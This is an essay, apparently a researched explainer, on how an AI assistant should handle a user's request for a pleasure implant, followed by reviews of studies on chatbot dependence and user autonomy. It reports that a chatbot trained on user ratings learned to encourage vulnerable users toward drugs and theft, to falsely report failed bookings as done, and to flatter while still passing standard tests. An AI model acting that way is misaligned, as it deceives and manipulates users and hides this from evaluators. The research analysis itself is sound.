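So far, Anna has asked for the implant, but the AI could also suggest it to her. In *Harmful Options*, Yudkowsky argues that an extra option can hurt real people, because they have to spend effort considering and resisting it. It shouldn't hurt a perfectly rational person, who can ignore it if it is worse than what they have. Yudkowsky recalls an experiment in which people who turned down a cookie did worse on later mental tests than people who ate it or never saw one. He also cites research suggesting that more options make people less satisfied, but a commenter pointed to later work that found no significant effect.

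Yudkowsky's best example, which doesn't depend on these experiments, is an imaginary computer game with a side corridor, always visible, that leads past every enemy and straight to the goal. A player who resolves never to use the corridor may still enjoy the game less. Similarly, if Anna's AI reminded her about the implant whenever work went badly, she might refuse it every time but find it harder and harder to care about the work.

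Yudkowsky took this further in *Devil's Offers* (December 2008). According to the summary quoted by MinibearRex (2013) in *seq rerun devils offers*, he thought it dangerous to live where one failure of resolve in a lifetime can lead to permanent addiction or a bad edit of one's own brain. Living that way requires a constant stern will, which may not be much fun. His example comes from John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*, in which helpful superintelligences give adults whatever they ask for, and nobody is allowed to cure a person who has ruined their own mind.

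Yudkowsky distinguishes between forbidding people to use powers they have developed themselves, letting them buy such powers, and giving them such powers unasked. He objects most to the last. He suggests using difficulty as a safeguard. People would have to learn neuroscience before they could stimulate their own pleasure centres, and he hopes they would be wise enough by then not to. That hope may be misplaced, since some doctors who understand opioids well still become addicted to them.

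Yudkowsky had once assured people that a superintelligence would respect their decisions. He now called that a self-deception, which he had kept up partly because he feared having to defend paternalism in public. He was ready to accept that a benevolent superintelligence might not offer certain choices.

But an AI that silently withholds an option is hard to hold to account, because Anna can't object if she doesn't know the option exists. As a reasonable compromise, the AI could answer her questions about implants truthfully but never advertise them. It could also ask her once, when she is calm, whether she wants to hear about such options.

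In an online discussion of wireheading, a commenter described several things an AI might do and asked whether each would be evidence that somebody had programmed it wrongly:

- It has instructions to respect people's autonomy and to try to keep them from hurting themselves, so it offers voluntary wireheading to people who threaten suicide.
- It offers wireheading to everyone, along with effective but unpleasant treatment for those who want to quit.
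- It makes the treatment final, so that nobody who has had it can go back.
- It bars practising wireheads from passing on their genes, partly to breed people who can be happy without its help.

The commenter gave no answers. In the first case, the offer reaches people when they are least able to judge it, though it might be defensible as an emergency measure if the effect soon wore off. In the second, starting is easy and stopping is unpleasant, but an AI that wanted people to choose freely should make stopping easier than starting. Making the treatment final seems acceptable if patients choose that themselves, and coercive if they don't. The ban on having children is the clearest sign of a fault, because the AI is using people's choices to carry out its own plan, which they never agreed to.

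### Goertzel's three goals

Some designers would make choice one goal among several. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) began with the goal of maximising happiness in the universe, but saw that it might lead to a single "universal orgasm" in which everything else ceased to exist. He therefore added growth, meaning an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. An AI pursuing only happiness and growth might still replace humans with something happier and more productive, so he also added choice. He called the combination Voluntary Joyous Growth. Under it, people may choose unhappiness or stagnation, but the AI does not have to obey their choice in every case.

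Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anna's ordinary life scores 6 for happiness and 6 for growth, while life with the implant scores 10 and 1. Ordinary life wins by 12 to 11. If she asks for the implant and getting her choice is worth 2 points, the implant wins by 13 to 12. If her choice is worth only half a point, ordinary life still wins by 12 to 11.5, and the AI refuses her. Goertzel gave no weights, so his principle doesn't settle the case. The result also depends on whether the AI counts only today's choice or also the later choices that the implant might prevent.

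Goertzel considered a version that puts choice first and uses happiness and growth only to settle conflicts between people. He saw it as a drawback that if everyone chose to live alone in a video game, nothing in this version would discourage them, even if they were unhappy and never grew. So he was prepared, at least in principle, to let other goals outweigh an informed choice that affected nobody else.

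He also hoped to build respect for choice into the structure of an AI. His Novamente system had many parts, each free to make its own choices within limits, and he thought this would make it natural for the whole system to value choice. The inference is weak, since a company can give its departments freedom and still treat its customers badly.

### Gamblers who bar themselves

People who expect to relapse already arrange to have their later requests refused. *Qualitative Experience of Self-Exclusion Programs* (Devault-Tousignant, Lavoie and colleagues, 2023) describes one such arrangement, self-exclusion, in which people bar themselves from a gambling venue or website.

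Some evidence suggests that self-exclusion helps. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* reviews a study by McCormick and colleagues, who found that participants had fewer symptoms of problem gambling after six months of self-exclusion. About a fifth had tried to breach the exclusion, and their symptoms fell less. These comparisons can't show how much of the improvement the exclusion caused. People tend to sign up when things are at their worst and might have improved anyway, and those who tried to get back in may have had the most severe problems to begin with.

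In another study in the review, Pickering and colleagues examined a programme that let gamblers bar themselves from many venues at once. Over periods of up to 24 months, about a third of the members gambled at one of those venues anyway. Those who complied did so mainly because they feared the embarrassment of being caught, although staff seem to miss many breaches.

Sweden's national self-exclusion service, Spelpaus, covers both physical venues and licensed websites. *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling* describes the rate of relapse despite exclusion as concerning and notes that people can still turn to illegal or overseas sites. Earlier data suggest that people who breach their exclusion may be more distressed and in greater need of treatment.

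An AI would be better than a busy doorman at noticing a forbidden request, but it can block only the requests made to it. If it refuses Anna when she is desperate, she may find an unlicensed clinic abroad. In *Exploring the Users' Perspective of the Nationwide Self-Exclusion Service for Gambling Disorder*, people who had used Spelpaus reported major advantages, but suggested linking exclusion to further help, possibly including treatment. They also wanted clearer obstacles to gambling again once the exclusion ended. Anna's AI could follow this advice by offering to call a doctor or a friend when it declines, and by not restoring her access automatically when a ban ends.

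Some of the Swedish users had excluded themselves to prove to someone close to them that they were willing to quit. A self-imposed ban can therefore reflect another person's wishes. If Anna's husband is with her when she asks the AI to refuse her the implant, the AI should ask her again when she is alone whether she wants it to refuse.

Casinos in some countries also exclude people who have not asked to be excluded. *Gambling Behavior of Excluded Gamblers in a Multi-venue Exclusion System* explains that an operator or a relative may start the process after noticing heavy losses or problem gambling. This is more paternalistic than self-exclusion, but the casino still refuses only its own services.

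### Directives for a future illness

Some psychiatric patients write self-binding directives for times when they are ill. A typical patient who does this has bipolar disorder and knows from experience that during a manic episode she feels well, spends her savings and rejects treatment. Between episodes, she asks her doctors to admit her to hospital as soon as the agreed warning signs appear, even if she objects. Dutch law provides a procedure for making such directives binding.

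These patients have been both ill and well more than once. A woman who has recovered from three episodes can compare her judgement in each state and say which she trusts. If she still endorses the directive after her doctors have used it, that is good evidence that it expresses her considered wish. Anna has never had an implant, so she would be writing her directive to guard against a state she knows only from descriptions, and she may never return to her old values to review it.

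A psychiatric directive can also authorise force, such as confinement or medication. Anna's AI only has to decline to book an operation. This makes it easier to justify holding her to her earlier instruction, because a mistake leaves her brain unchanged. Suppose she had instead told the AI to have the implant fitted on her fiftieth birthday, however much she protested at the time. Following that instruction would be far harder to justify, and if she said no when the day came, the AI should not go ahead.

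How Anna can withdraw the directive still matters. It wouldn't protect her if she could cancel it with a single request, but if she could never cancel it, she would be bound at sixty by a decision she made at thirty. When she writes it, she could specify that a cancellation takes effect only after she has confirmed it several times over, say, three months. This would make it hard for her to cancel because of a craving that comes in bursts, but she could still cancel if she had really changed her mind.

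### When two people's wishes conflict

All these positions leave Anna free to decide about her own brain. In 1970, the economist Amartya Sen proved that even this modest freedom can conflict with giving people what they unanimously want. His example involved two people and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, but the same conflict can arise with an implant.

Suppose the clinic has one device left, and the same AI serves Anna and her brother Ben. Ben dislikes wireheading and hopes nobody takes the device, but he would rather use it himself than have Anna use it. Anna would like the device, but she thinks Ben needs it more because he is gloomy, and she would hate for it to go unused.

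| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Ben has it | Anna has it | Nobody has it |
| Ben | Nobody has it | Ben has it | Anna has it |

Suppose each person can decide whether they or nobody should have the device. Anna's decision ranks "Anna has it" above "nobody has it", and Ben's ranks "nobody has it" above "Ben has it". Both prefer "Ben has it" to "Anna has it". These rankings form a cycle, so whatever the AI does, it either overrides someone's decision about their own head or chooses an outcome that both like less than an available alternative.

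An AI that prioritized unanimous wishes would give the implant to Ben, the one person who doesn't want it. It could avoid this by ignoring preferences about other people's private affairs. Sen later suggested that people may not want all their own preferences to count. If Ben agrees that his feelings about Anna's brain shouldn't decide what happens to it, the AI can let her have the device. The two could also make a deal that Ben will take the device so that Anna won't, and both would gain by their own rankings. But Ben would be agreeing to brain surgery only to protect his sister, and an AI that cared about his reasons should hesitate before arranging the deal.

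### Critch's boundaries

Letting people decide what happens in their own heads requires some account of where a person ends and their surroundings begin. In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, Critch (2022) describes a boundary as something like a membrane that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its surroundings. His examples include skin, a garden fence and a national border. There is often a procedure for crossing a boundary, such as asking permission before hugging your boss.

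Boundaries also affect bargaining. Theories of negotiation usually assume that each side has a fixed outcome to fall back on if talks fail. Critch points out that this fallback is of little use unless something protects it from what happens in the talks, such as each person always being able to go home safely. Ben's fallback is to leave with his brain unaltered, so the AI must not treat his place in the unanimous ranking as consent to surgery. If Anna threatened to take the device just to make him accept it, she would weaken that protection.

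The formal version, in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, divides the world into four parts. Applied to Anna, *V* is what goes on inside her, *P* is the part of her boundary that takes in influences, such as her senses, *A* is the part through which she acts, and *E* is everything else. Critch then measures *infiltration*, the influence that gets inside without passing through *P*. At each time *t*, it is the mutual information

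I(*V*<sub>t+1</sub>, *A*<sub>t+1</sub> ; *E*<sub>t</sub> | *V*<sub>t</sub>, *A*<sub>t</sub>, *P*<sub>t</sub>)

Infiltration is the number of bits of information the outside world provides about Anna's next state, beyond what her present state and sensory input already provide. If a friend talks her out of the implant, infiltration is roughly zero, because his words reach her through her ears. Suppose instead that a computer at the clinic flips a fair coin every second to decide whether to send a pulse of current into her brain, and each pulse has an unmistakable effect. Infiltration is then one bit per second.

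In this example, the infiltration measure fails if the current is always on. The computer's state then never varies, so it provides no new information, infiltration falls to zero, and the most complete form of wireheading goes undetected. A commenter on the definition pointed out that the result depends on which histories one considers, and proposed measuring what would happen if somebody intervened. If switching the current off would change Anna, the computer is influencing her even though its state never varies. Infiltration also misses manipulation, because a clever salesman reaches her through her senses just as an honest friend does.

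Critch doesn't count every boundary crossing as a violation. When two single-celled organisms open their membranes to exchange DNA, neither violates the other if each opened through its own decision-making process. By this standard, surgery that Anna has chosen respects her boundary. But Critch also defines a living system as one whose decisions maintain its boundary and its decision-making. If the implant would end her capacity to decide about anything else, she would be consenting to something close to Mill's slavery contract. Critch hopes that people who disagree about values can still agree about boundaries, because boundaries are easier for others to observe than preferences. He labels part of this argument speculative.

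### Norms for an assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that designers would do better to ask what a good assistant would do than to look for the right set of preferences to satisfy. People build their preferences out of values and reasons, and preferences change, conflict, and sometimes adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings. Maximising a score may be fine for buying groceries, where people can easily trade price against quality, but for an assistant involved in a person's whole life, they recommend standards that suit its role.

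On this account, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, or that a preference from one part of life applies in another. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without claiming to know which option is best. It can put their values ahead of an immediate request, and it lets those values develop without manipulating them. It also respects other people, so it might try to calm someone who wants to hurt another person out of anger, and it might refuse a request to do the harm itself.

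These norms explain why an assistant may decline a request without proving that it knows better. A pharmacist can refuse to sell a stranger a huge quantity of sleeping pills without a theory of what is good for that person. Norms are also easier to inspect than a prediction about Anna's future self, and some developers have begun to publish rules for their systems. But under this account the assistant should allow only "normatively acceptable" ways for values to change, and the hardest question, whether the implant is one of them, remains open.

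Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that the people affected should negotiate the standards, and they don't claim to know what those standards would be. They prefer negotiation to adding up everyone's preferences, partly because a majority may be insensitive to harm that falls on a few. In some cases, they would give more say to the people a harm affects most directly, who also tend to know the most about it.

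That last suggestion is hard to apply to wireheading. People with implants would know more than anyone about living with one, but the implant may have produced their approval of it. Recovering addicts understand craving, but they may generalise too readily from drugs to a device that works differently. A fair negotiation would hear both groups without letting either decide for everyone. It would probably also include anyone who has had an implant removed.

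### Four requests from Anna

The positions can be compared on four requests:

- Anna wants to try a device for an hour. It sits outside her skull, and a timer she can't extend switches it off.
- She wants the permanent implant.
- She has used a temporary device for several weeks, the clinic has taken it back, and in withdrawal she begs the AI to get her another.
- She asks for the permanent implant, having told the AI last spring to refuse if she ever did.

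| Request | Honour any informed request | Intervene only if choice is impaired | Act on the extrapolated wish | Follow the norms of a good assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour trial | Book it | Check she understands the risks, then book it | Book it if she would approve on reflection | Explain the risks, then book it |
| Permanent implant | Inform her, then book it | Delay to test the choice, then book it if she passes | Refuse if she would reject it on reflection | Discuss her reasons, wait, then let her decide |
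| Request in withdrawal | Inform her, then book it | Wait until the withdrawal passes | Refuse if she would reject it when well | Get her medical help and wait |
| Request she had forbidden | Unclear, since both instructions were informed | Keep refusing unless she revokes the ban with a clear head | Follow whichever instruction she would endorse on reflection | Remind her of the ban and apply its terms for cancelling |

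The trial causes little disagreement if the device is as harmless as the clinic claims. A few people may find an hour of extreme pleasure hard to forget, so the AI should first ask Anna about past addictions. It should also avoid scheduling the trial on a day when she has another important decision to make.

The first position looks worst during withdrawal. Anna may know every relevant fact and describe her situation accurately, but her request comes from a state that the device produced. Waiting means some days of distress, which a doctor can treat. If she still wants a device when the withdrawal is over, the AI can consider that request like any other. It can't assume that the craving has gone by then, since sensitised wanting can last for months. It should also watch for requests that appear only when something reminds her of the device.

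The first position doesn't settle how to handle the forbidden request, because the ban and the request are both informed instructions from the same person. Always following the latest instruction would make self-binding impossible. The other positions do better, though they can disagree if Anna calmly cancels the ban and the AI still predicts that she would regret it after years of reflection. Soft paternalism seems right in this case, because she has met the terms she wrote for cancelling the ban and nobody can check the prediction.

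The AI has good reasons to ask Anna questions and wait before arranging the permanent implant. If she then answers well on several occasions, it should book the operation under both soft paternalism and the simplest position, and the norms of a good assistant also leave the decision with her. Only the extrapolated wish could justify a lasting refusal, and the AI would need much stronger evidence of that wish than anyone now knows how to produce. If the AI's makers still don't want it to take part, it could tell her so plainly, give her the clinic's number and not interfere with her money or messages.

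### What reversibility changes

The AI would have less reason to hesitate if surgeons could remove the implant. Suppose there is a 70% chance that Anna would want it on reflection. Having it would then be worth 10 to her. If she wouldn't want it, keeping it for life would cost her 40, but having it removed after a year would cost her only 2. All these numbers are invented. Compared with never having the implant, which scores 0, the expected results are:

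- permanent implant: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5
- implant that always comes out if she wouldn't want it on reflection: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.4

The second figure assumes that Anna gets the implant removed whenever it goes against her considered wish. But the implant may make her want to keep it, in which case a surgeon's ability to remove it would do little to limit the loss. If she would ask for its removal in only a quarter of the cases where it goes against her considered wish, the average loss in those cases is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 40 = 30.5, and the expected result is 7 − 0.3 × 30.5 = −2.15. She would have to ask for removal in at least 44% of those cases for the implant to be worth trying.

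The clinic could instead design the device to switch itself off every few months and stay off until Anna renews it. She would make each decision after any withdrawal had passed, and the AI could remind her what she said before the first operation. That brings the expected result back towards 6.4, if her old values return when the device is off. If they don't, she will renew it every time, and the change in her will be permanent even though the device can be removed. Before the AI treats even a removable implant as reversible, it should therefore find out from earlier patients how fully their former interests returned during the pauses, and how long that took.

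## Checking whether present AI systems respect users' considered wishes

Nobody can yet buy Anna's implant, but an assistant trained on what its users approve of in the moment may learn to please them in ways they would reject on reflection. Users' approval is a poor check for this problem if the assistant helped to produce that approval. Researchers have looked for the problem in simulations, records of real conversations, and trials lasting several weeks.

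### An experiment with simulated users

Companies that run chatbots collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are free and show what customers like. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a chatbot learns when it is trained on such ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. In most of the tests, another copy of the same model played the users and rated the replies. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot towards replies that got a thumbs-up and away from those that got a thumbs-down, then repeated this with new conversations.

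Some users described a problem, such as a temptation to take drugs. Others asked the chatbot to book a trip with a tool that failed without their seeing it. A third group wanted advice on whether to try something harmful for the first time, and a fourth asked political questions. When every simulated user rewarded bad replies, the chatbot began within a few rounds to encourage people to take drugs or steal, claim that failed bookings had gone through, and agree with extreme political views.

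Few real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging a relapse, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy conversations with only a small share of "gameable" users, who would reward harmful encouragement. Background notes described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. When 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot still learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else suitable advice. It did so even when the notes did not describe anyone as gullible.

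A developer could easily miss this, because 98 users in 100 would have nothing to report. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this chatbot and the original. Adding safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the chatbot's scores on those tests. The researchers also had another model remove bad conversations from the training data. The chatbot then stopped lying about bookings but began talking users out of their trips, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

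Williams and colleagues also let one trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. The researchers acknowledge that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answers. Still, an AI that claims to serve someone's deeper wishes could justify whatever earns it approval in the same way.

No real person took part in the experiment, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some users gameable. The results show what this kind of training can produce, but not how often commercial products behave this way. The same behaviour appeared in other models with up to 27 billion parameters, but all of them are small and old by present standards.

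A milder problem soon appeared in a real product, ChatGPT. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because the update flattered users too much. The company said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

Most developers don't train directly on raw ratings. They often use a *preference model*, a program that predicts which of several replies people would prefer. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited a chatbot to take over the user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. When it had more replies to choose from, the share of chosen replies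 that took over the user's judgement changed little. So unlike the simulated users, this preference model did not push the chatbot towards manipulation, but it gave users little protection from it.

### Loss of autonomy in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues also examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript seldom reveals what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. A chatbot might create this potential by, for example, confirming a user's delusion, acting as the judge of right and wrong, or making decisions that depend on the user's values.

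Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 such cases daily. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three kinds of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

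In some transcripts, the researchers found signs of actual harm. People asked Claude for word-for-word messages to partners or relatives, sent them, and came back upset. Some said "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. The researchers found signs that people had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, and signs that they had adopted false beliefs in 0.048%. These are probably underestimates, because many people who regret taking a chatbot's advice never tell it.

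The researchers then took more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated and looked at how often the rating was a thumbs-up:

| Conversations | Share of thumbs-up ratings |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted false beliefs | Above average |
| Signs that the user had acted, or judged, against their own values | Well below average |

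Users in the last group had often expressed regret, which explains their low ratings. Those who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept believing them. Some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, yet they were more satisfied than the average user.

The data are consistent with people liking these conversations at first and regretting them later, but they don't establish it, because the ratings in each row come from different conversations. Nobody asked the same user to rate the same conversation twice. Someone who gave a thumbs-up in the evening and regretted the advice a month later would still count as satisfied.

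The measurements are also rough. Claude itself classified the conversations, and more than 95% of its classifications fell within one level of a human's. But the scale has only four levels, from none to severe, so an error of one level can turn a mild case into a moderate one. In conversations that users had rated, the potential for disempowerment seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether Claude, its users, or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed.

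### Trials lasting several weeks

Randomised trials give better evidence of a chatbot's effects than conversation records, which can't show what would have happened to the same people without the chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest, a four-week trial of 981 people by researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the AI, and problematic use.

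Fang and colleagues detected no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any of these outcomes. But people who used the chatbot more did worse, whichever condition they were in. Because participants chose how much to use it, this doesn't show that heavy use harmed them. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could compare ways of using one but couldn't measure the effect of using one at all.

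Guingrich and Graziano (2025) included such a group in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. Four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). So the fact that people return to something doesn't prove that it is unusually habit-forming.

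Participants who wanted company more tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported a larger effect on their relationships. Because that measure counts both helpful and harmful effects, the finding suggests who is most affected, but not whether the chatbot is good for them.

In a smaller exploratory study, researchers encouraged 89 people to use commercial chatbots for social and emotional conversations over five weeks, while 60 others used AI and the internet as usual. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* reports a significant increase in perceived attachment.

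The most informative trial for Anna's question separates wanting from liking. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They altered one language model's internal activity to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned people to a version, and also assigned them to discuss either personal matters or British politics. A separate group of 1,506 people talked to the AI only once and answered questions a month later.

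At the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points. But sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, and grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. People who had used those versions also expressed more interest in future AI companionship, although they had not found them more helpful.

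Kirk and colleagues then classified each person by whether liking and wanting had risen or fallen:

| | Wanted it more | Did not want it more |
|---|---|---|
| **Liked it more** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liked it less** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

They regard the 23% who liked the AI less but wanted it more as showing signs of dependency. But this pattern was also common among people who used cold versions of the AI. The reported odds imply a rate of about 21% for them, against roughly 25% for people who used relationship-seeking versions. Only one extra person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one. When people also discussed personal matters, as they typically would with a companion, the effect was about twice as large, at one extra person in every 11.

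The study measured wanting by how sad people felt when conversations ended, which is also much milder than the craving in Robinson and Berridge's research. Much of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. But their behaviour suggests that wanting did increase. At the end of the month, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI, and the odds of doing so were about twice as high as in the group that had talked to it once.

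Using the relationship-seeking versions for a month had no measurable effect on emotional or social health. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, but no worse than people who had talked to the AI only once. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that such conversations waste time people could have spent better, rather than doing direct harm. Their volunteers came from the general population, and the result may not hold for people in a crisis or for years of use.

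The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites studies that link heavy use of AI companions to more loneliness, others in which chatbots reduced loneliness, and at least one that found no measurable effect. A newer paper, *Living with AI Companions* (2026), concludes that sustained companionship with AI predicts lower well-being through less contact with other people. This is weaker evidence about causes than a randomised trial would provide, but the trials so far have lasted only weeks.

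### Heavy use and use that people regret

Most of these studies measure how much people use a chatbot, how attached they feel, or how well they are doing. None of these measures shows whether people use the chatbot the way they would want to on reflection. A housebound man might talk to a chatbot for three hours a day and, after much thought, be glad he does, while a student might use one for 20 minutes each evening and wish each time she had phoned her sister.

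*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a group that Liu and colleagues call "satisfied dependents", who report both less loneliness and more problematic use. Whether a chatbot has failed these people depends on what they would say about their dependence after thinking it over. Sharma and colleagues likewise don't treat reliance or deference as harmful in itself. Someone who can use satellite navigation but can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill, but is no less able to live by their own values.

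Regret is a better sign than hours of use, but it can be hard to interpret. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes a participant who felt sad to be confiding in an AI because there seemed to be nobody else. That person may regret having no one else to talk to, and might be worse off without the chatbot. In another case from the same research, an AI companion called Alaric tended to answer a user with support and expressions of care, which may have reinforced the user's reliance on their romantic relationship. The user told Alaric how much it meant to them and that it hurt to see it stuck. Someone who worries about a companion may feel guilty about leaving, and report no regret because the companion seems to need them.

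Researchers need to find out what people want before they start using a chatbot, as Allcott and colleagues did for phone use by letting people set limits in advance. They also need to ask people again once the chatbot's influence has had time to fade.

### What developers have promised

Anthropic uses a standard close to a considered wish in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. Reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but someone who has said they want to improve might not endorse relying on Claude to write it. Claude may give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude because it adds something to their lives, as a trusted friend does, and not because they feel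 compelled to.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, deals more with particular kinds of behaviour. In a section added in October 2025, OpenAI says the assistant should support people's ties to others and avoid language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. The Model Spec also tells the assistant not to flatter.

OpenAI's rule is easier to check, because a reader can look for the forbidden language in a transcript. But a chatbot could break that rule by giving the housebound man what he would choose after reflection. Anthropic's rule would allow for his wishes, but nobody can tell from one conversation whether Claude has followed it.

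Some published tests measure behaviour of this kind. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 97% of difficult conversations about emotional reliance, up from 50% for the previous version. The company designed the test and graded it automatically, so the figures show progress by its own standard. *CoMPASS* (2026) offers an alternative, a benchmark of longer conversations in which the user is isolated, depends almost totally on the chatbot, and treats it as one of the most important relationships in their life. The cases are deliberately extreme, so that people who disagree about AI companions can agree that a chatbot should not encourage such behaviour.

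Both tests can catch a chatbot that responds badly to someone who is already dependent, but neither involves asking real users, weeks later, whether they endorse how they used the chatbot. Anthropic's standard depends on that answer, which the trials described above didn't collect in that form either.

### Laws on dependence

China adopted measures for human-like AI services in 2026. The draft, which its internet regulator published in December 2025, barred providers from making addiction or the replacement of human contact a design goal. It also required them to assess how dependent users were becoming, intervene in extreme cases, suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, and make it easy to leave.

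California's companion-chatbot law, which took effect in January 2026, requires less of companies. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break. The law sets no general limit on how dependent an adult may become on a chatbot.

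A reminder after two or three hours depends only on session length, so it treats satisfied and regretful users alike. It would interrupt the housebound man but never reach the student. The Chinese draft went further by requiring companies to assess users' dependence, but a company can do that only by watching users closely, and some users would also object to that on reflection.

### A test of considered wishes

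With a survey tool, volunteers and permission to record how long they use an assistant, a researcher could test whether it respects their considered wishes. The trial should compare the ordinary assistant with an altered version. If the worry is emotional language, the altered version would omit it but be just as capable otherwise. Comparing the assistant with word games would show whether chatbots in general affect people, but not which feature is responsible. A third group should use whatever they normally use and answer the survey only at the start and end, because frequent questions about people's wishes might change how they behave.

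**Before use.** The researcher asks people the same questions on two calm days a week apart:

- How much time do you want to spend with the assistant, and on what?
- Which decisions do you want to keep for yourself?
- Is there anyone you would like to talk to more often?
- If you go past the limits you have just described, should the assistant remind you, stop, or leave you alone?

People who give very different answers on the two days don't yet have a settled wish, and the researcher should analyse their results separately.

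**During use.** For at least four weeks, the software records how long people use the assistant, and people rate a few conversations right after each one. Once a week, they report how much they enjoy the assistant, how strongly they feel drawn to it, and whether they have used it for longer than they meant to. Asking separately about enjoyment and feeling drawn to the assistant would show whether they diverge, as they did in Kirk's trial.

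**Weeks after use.** People then go without the assistant for four weeks, provided none of them depends on it for safety. At the end of the break, the researcher asks how much they would have liked to use it, and shows them their original answers only after they respond, so that they don't just repeat those answers. People also reread some of their conversations and rate them again without seeing their earlier ratings.

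This second rating would supply what the Claude data lack. Suppose people rate conversations with the ordinary assistant at 80 out of 100 right afterward, and those with the altered one at 74. After the break, they lower the ordinary assistant's rating to 62 and the altered one's to 71. They would then prefer the altered assistant on reflection, so a company that trained on the first set of ratings would choose the wrong version.

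The researcher should decide what counts as a breach before seeing any results:

| What users report after the break | Comparison with the altered assistant | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| They used it heavily, as they had planned, and are glad they did | Any | No breach |
| They used it more than they had planned, and regret it | Regret is more common with the ordinary assistant | Breach |
| They used it more than they had planned, and regret it | Regret is equally common with both | The feature is probably not to blame |
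| They used it more than they had planned, but now approve | Approval is more common with the ordinary assistant | The assistant may have changed their wishes |

The last result would be the hardest to judge, because it resembles Anna's satisfaction with her implant. The researcher could read the conversations to see what caused the change. A woman who planned to use the assistant only for recipes may have found that it could also help with her tax return. The assistant may have told another woman every night that nobody else understood her. Her approval is more credible if it survives a break from the assistant, but that can't prove that her new wish is better than the old one.

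An evaluator can identify one kind of breach without statistics. If a user asked the assistant beforehand to stop after half an hour, and the transcripts show it coaxing them to stay longer, it has ignored a clear instruction.

The trial would have to be fairly large. If 10% of people regret their use of the altered assistant and 15% regret their use of the ordinary one, the researcher needs about 690 people in each of those groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 183 people in all, as in the Replika study, regret would have to rise from 10% to about 26% for the same chance of detection. The researcher should also keep contacting people who drop out, because if those who regret their use leave the study, the assistant will look better than it is.

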